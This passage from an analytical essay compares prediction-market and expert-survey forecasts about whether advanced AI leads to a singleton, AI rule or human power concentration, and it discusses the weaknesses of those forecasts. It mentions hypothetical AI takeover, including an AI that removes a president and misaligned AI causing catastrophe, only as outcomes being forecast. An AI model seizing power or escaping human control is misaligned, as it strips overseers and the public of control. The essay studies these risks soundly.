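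According to a comment under the market, the test is whether the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before anyone creates a second. Whom it obeys doesn't matter, so a president who used it to crush every rival or an AI that had removed the president might count. But a dictator who ruled the world with two superintelligences from different companies might not. An AI that was stronger than any one government but weaker than several together would count, although it wouldn't be a singleton.

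### AI rule and human rule

Two forecasts separate worlds run by AI from worlds run by people, using five scenarios associated with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In Singularia, autonomous AIs act as "benevolent gods", and in Paperclipalypse, AI causes human extinction or something similar. Human civilisation recognisably continues in the other three scenarios. AI brings great advances in Futurama, does great harm in AI-Dystopia, and has no huge effect in AI-Fizzle.

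By early 2025, 220 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). They gave Singularia 19.9% and Paperclipalypse 18.1%, or 38% together. In Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, the combined probability of these two worlds fell from 50% in April 2025 to 45% that December, while that of the three human worlds rose from 50% to 55%.

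This is a small move from AI rule towards human rule, but not towards human *takeover*. Futurama, the happy outcome, gained six points, while AI-Dystopia fell from 10% to 9%. AI-Dystopia is also a poor measure of rule by a small group, because it could include any world in which AI has done great harm without ending civilisation. The change also came from very little trading. Between April and December, total trading on Manifold rose by 137 units of play money, from 9,794 to 9,931.

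None of the other forecasts tracks how the probability of AI takeover has changed relative to that of human takeover. To measure the change, someone would have to ask the same people every year or so for separate probabilities of AI takeover, human takeover and neither.

### Surveys of experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all three.

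The experts gave an average 18% chance that "power centralization" would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions against AI risks, and 11% if they took cost-effective ones. For misaligned AI, the averages were about 17% and 9%. The margin of error on the 18% is 12% to 25%, so the survey doesn't show which danger the experts thought greater. One of them called centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it.

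Both figures include outcomes other than takeover. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on the scale of "authoritarian lock-in". The definition of power centralization also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An AI monopoly that cost other people more than $100 billion might therefore qualify without anyone seizing power.

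Another panel was also concerned about concentrated power. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and other specialists in mid-2024. Of the risks to democratic societies, concentration of power worried the most people, at 55%, ahead of disinformation at 46%, though only 22 people took part in that round, so 55% is 12 people. The panel also ranked the power of a few major companies among the top two emerging issues in AI governance, so many of its members may have been thinking of market dominance rather than coups.

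The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes the most specific question about authoritarian rule, which a panel of experts and superforecasters answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, however, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight countries would become authoritarian too.

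If those eight countries had equal and independent chances, the panel's 25% would imply about a 12% chance for each, close to Davidson's guess of 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States. But the panel was forecasting authoritarian rule by any route, including the slow erosion of courts and elections, and countries may well influence one another. If four authoritarian powers kept one another in check, that would also be a multipolar world.

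Foreign policy specialists disagreed about whether the ability to build the best AI would stay concentrated. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, collected 362 responses between April and June 2026, mostly from its own members. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expected a few actors to have this ability in 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only 10% chose a point near the middle of the survey's scale.

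That narrow majority depends on the respondents' ages. Only 32% of those aged 65 or over, the largest age group, expected concentration, compared with about 57% of those aged 35 to 64.

The most concentrated end of the scale stood for two or three actors, so respondents couldn't use it to forecast a single winner. Another item in the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, let them choose American dominance, Chinese dominance, a duopoly or a world with at least five leading actors, but not rule by AI itself. Dominance meant only that the other country had fallen significantly behind in AI.

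Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 75% of respondents thought non-state actors would gain leverage over states, and almost 70% thought AI laboratories would gain the most. Leverage includes economic and political power, so these expectations are compatible with the 6% chance that Metaculus users gave to an AI company becoming a military power.

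### Which figures can be compared

| Event | Condition | Who would rule | Horizon | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A singleton | Transformative AI | Anyone | 2050 | 50% in 2024, 33% in 2025 | Metaculus |
| One superintelligence becomes stronger than any government | None | An AI, or whoever controls it | 2300 | 64% | Manifold |
| The same | None | The same | None given | 75% | Anthis |
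| AI runs the world or has ended humanity | None | AI | 2150 | 50%, then 45% | Manifold |
| One AI company dominates the world economy | AGI without human extinction | A company | Five years after AGI | 3% to 7% | Metaculus |
| An AI company is a military power | AGI without human extinction | A company | Five years after AGI | 10%, then 6% | Metaculus |
| The US government takes control of an AI company or project | None | A government | Before 2029 | 20% | will_aldred |
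| At least two more large economies become authoritarian | Rapid AI progress | Humans, country by country | 2040 | About 25% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Power centralization causes a catastrophe | No new precautions | Companies, states or small groups | 2030 | 18% | Saeri and colleagues |
| Misaligned AI causes a catastrophe | No new precautions | Not specified | 2030 | About 17% | Saeri and colleagues |
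| A few actors can build the best AI | None | Not specified | 2035 | 46% of respondents | Brandt and Segal |

The safest comparisons are between answers to the same question at different times. The two company questions can also be compared, since they share a condition and a time horizon, and so can the two catastrophe figures from the Delphi study. Most other pairs are hard to compare because they differ in at least two columns. None of the figures can be compared with those from the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, because that survey's estimates were conditional on a catastrophe.

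The 46% in the last row is a share of people, not a probability. If 46% of people think concentration has a 60% chance and the rest think it has a 10% chance, the average probability is 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem in 2025, when it reported 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress. The 23% was panelists' prediction of the share of their colleagues who would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The institute changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

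The mean and median of a set of forecasts can also differ widely. By October 2024, 32 people on Metaculus had forecast whether one company would dominate the economy. Their median was 7% and their mean was 14.1%, because a few people gave much higher numbers than the rest. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians.

This may partly explain why the two expert panels' estimates seem so different. The Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 and, if such an event happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, for any kind of AI accident or attack. The Delphi experts gave an 18% chance of a catastrophe from power centralization alone by 2030. Their definition included damage to democracy, which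 the Institute's question didn't. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

### Few forecasters, distant dates and no payoff

Far fewer people forecast who will hold power than when AGI will arrive. About 1,900 people had forecast the date of the first general AI on Metaculus by October 2026. A year earlier, 451 had answered Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition to a world with radically smarter-than-human* (2020), compared with 59 for the singleton question. A small group can still forecast well if its members know the subject and keep their answers up to date, but nobody seems to have been updating Manifold's market about a single superintelligence, which had the same price, the same 18 traders and the same trading volume in April and December 2025.

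Traders have little reason to correct that price. A trader who was certain the answer was no could pay 36 units in 2025 and receive 100 when the market closes in 2300, a return of about 0.4% a year. The trader could sell sooner at a profit only if other people's trades moved the price. According to the description of the five-worlds market, 2050 and 2150 are "both too late for profit-seeking bets".

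Distant dates also prevent forecasters from learning from their mistakes. No forecast about a singleton has been settled yet, so readers can't tell whose 33% or 75% deserves more trust. Forecasters have done poorly even on AI questions settled within a few years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would improve on three well-known tests.

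If humanity dies out, nobody receives points or play money for having predicted it, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should put the chance of extinction at zero, whatever they believe. In October 2026 the median on Metaculus for human extinction within five years of AGI was 1%, with 168 forecasters. It is hard to know how closely that figure reflects what they believed. The 18.1% for Paperclipalypse came from a different question with a later deadline, so the two figures aren't strictly inconsistent.

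A takeover that left people alive could also end forecasting websites. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance of a singleton, and that half of all singletons would shut the website down. The website would then survive in 80% of cases, and a singleton would exist in a quarter of those, so the forecaster would get the best expected score by answering 25% instead of 40%. This incentive could make the singleton forecast too low, but it doesn't easily explain why the forecast fell during 2025, because it already existed in 2024.
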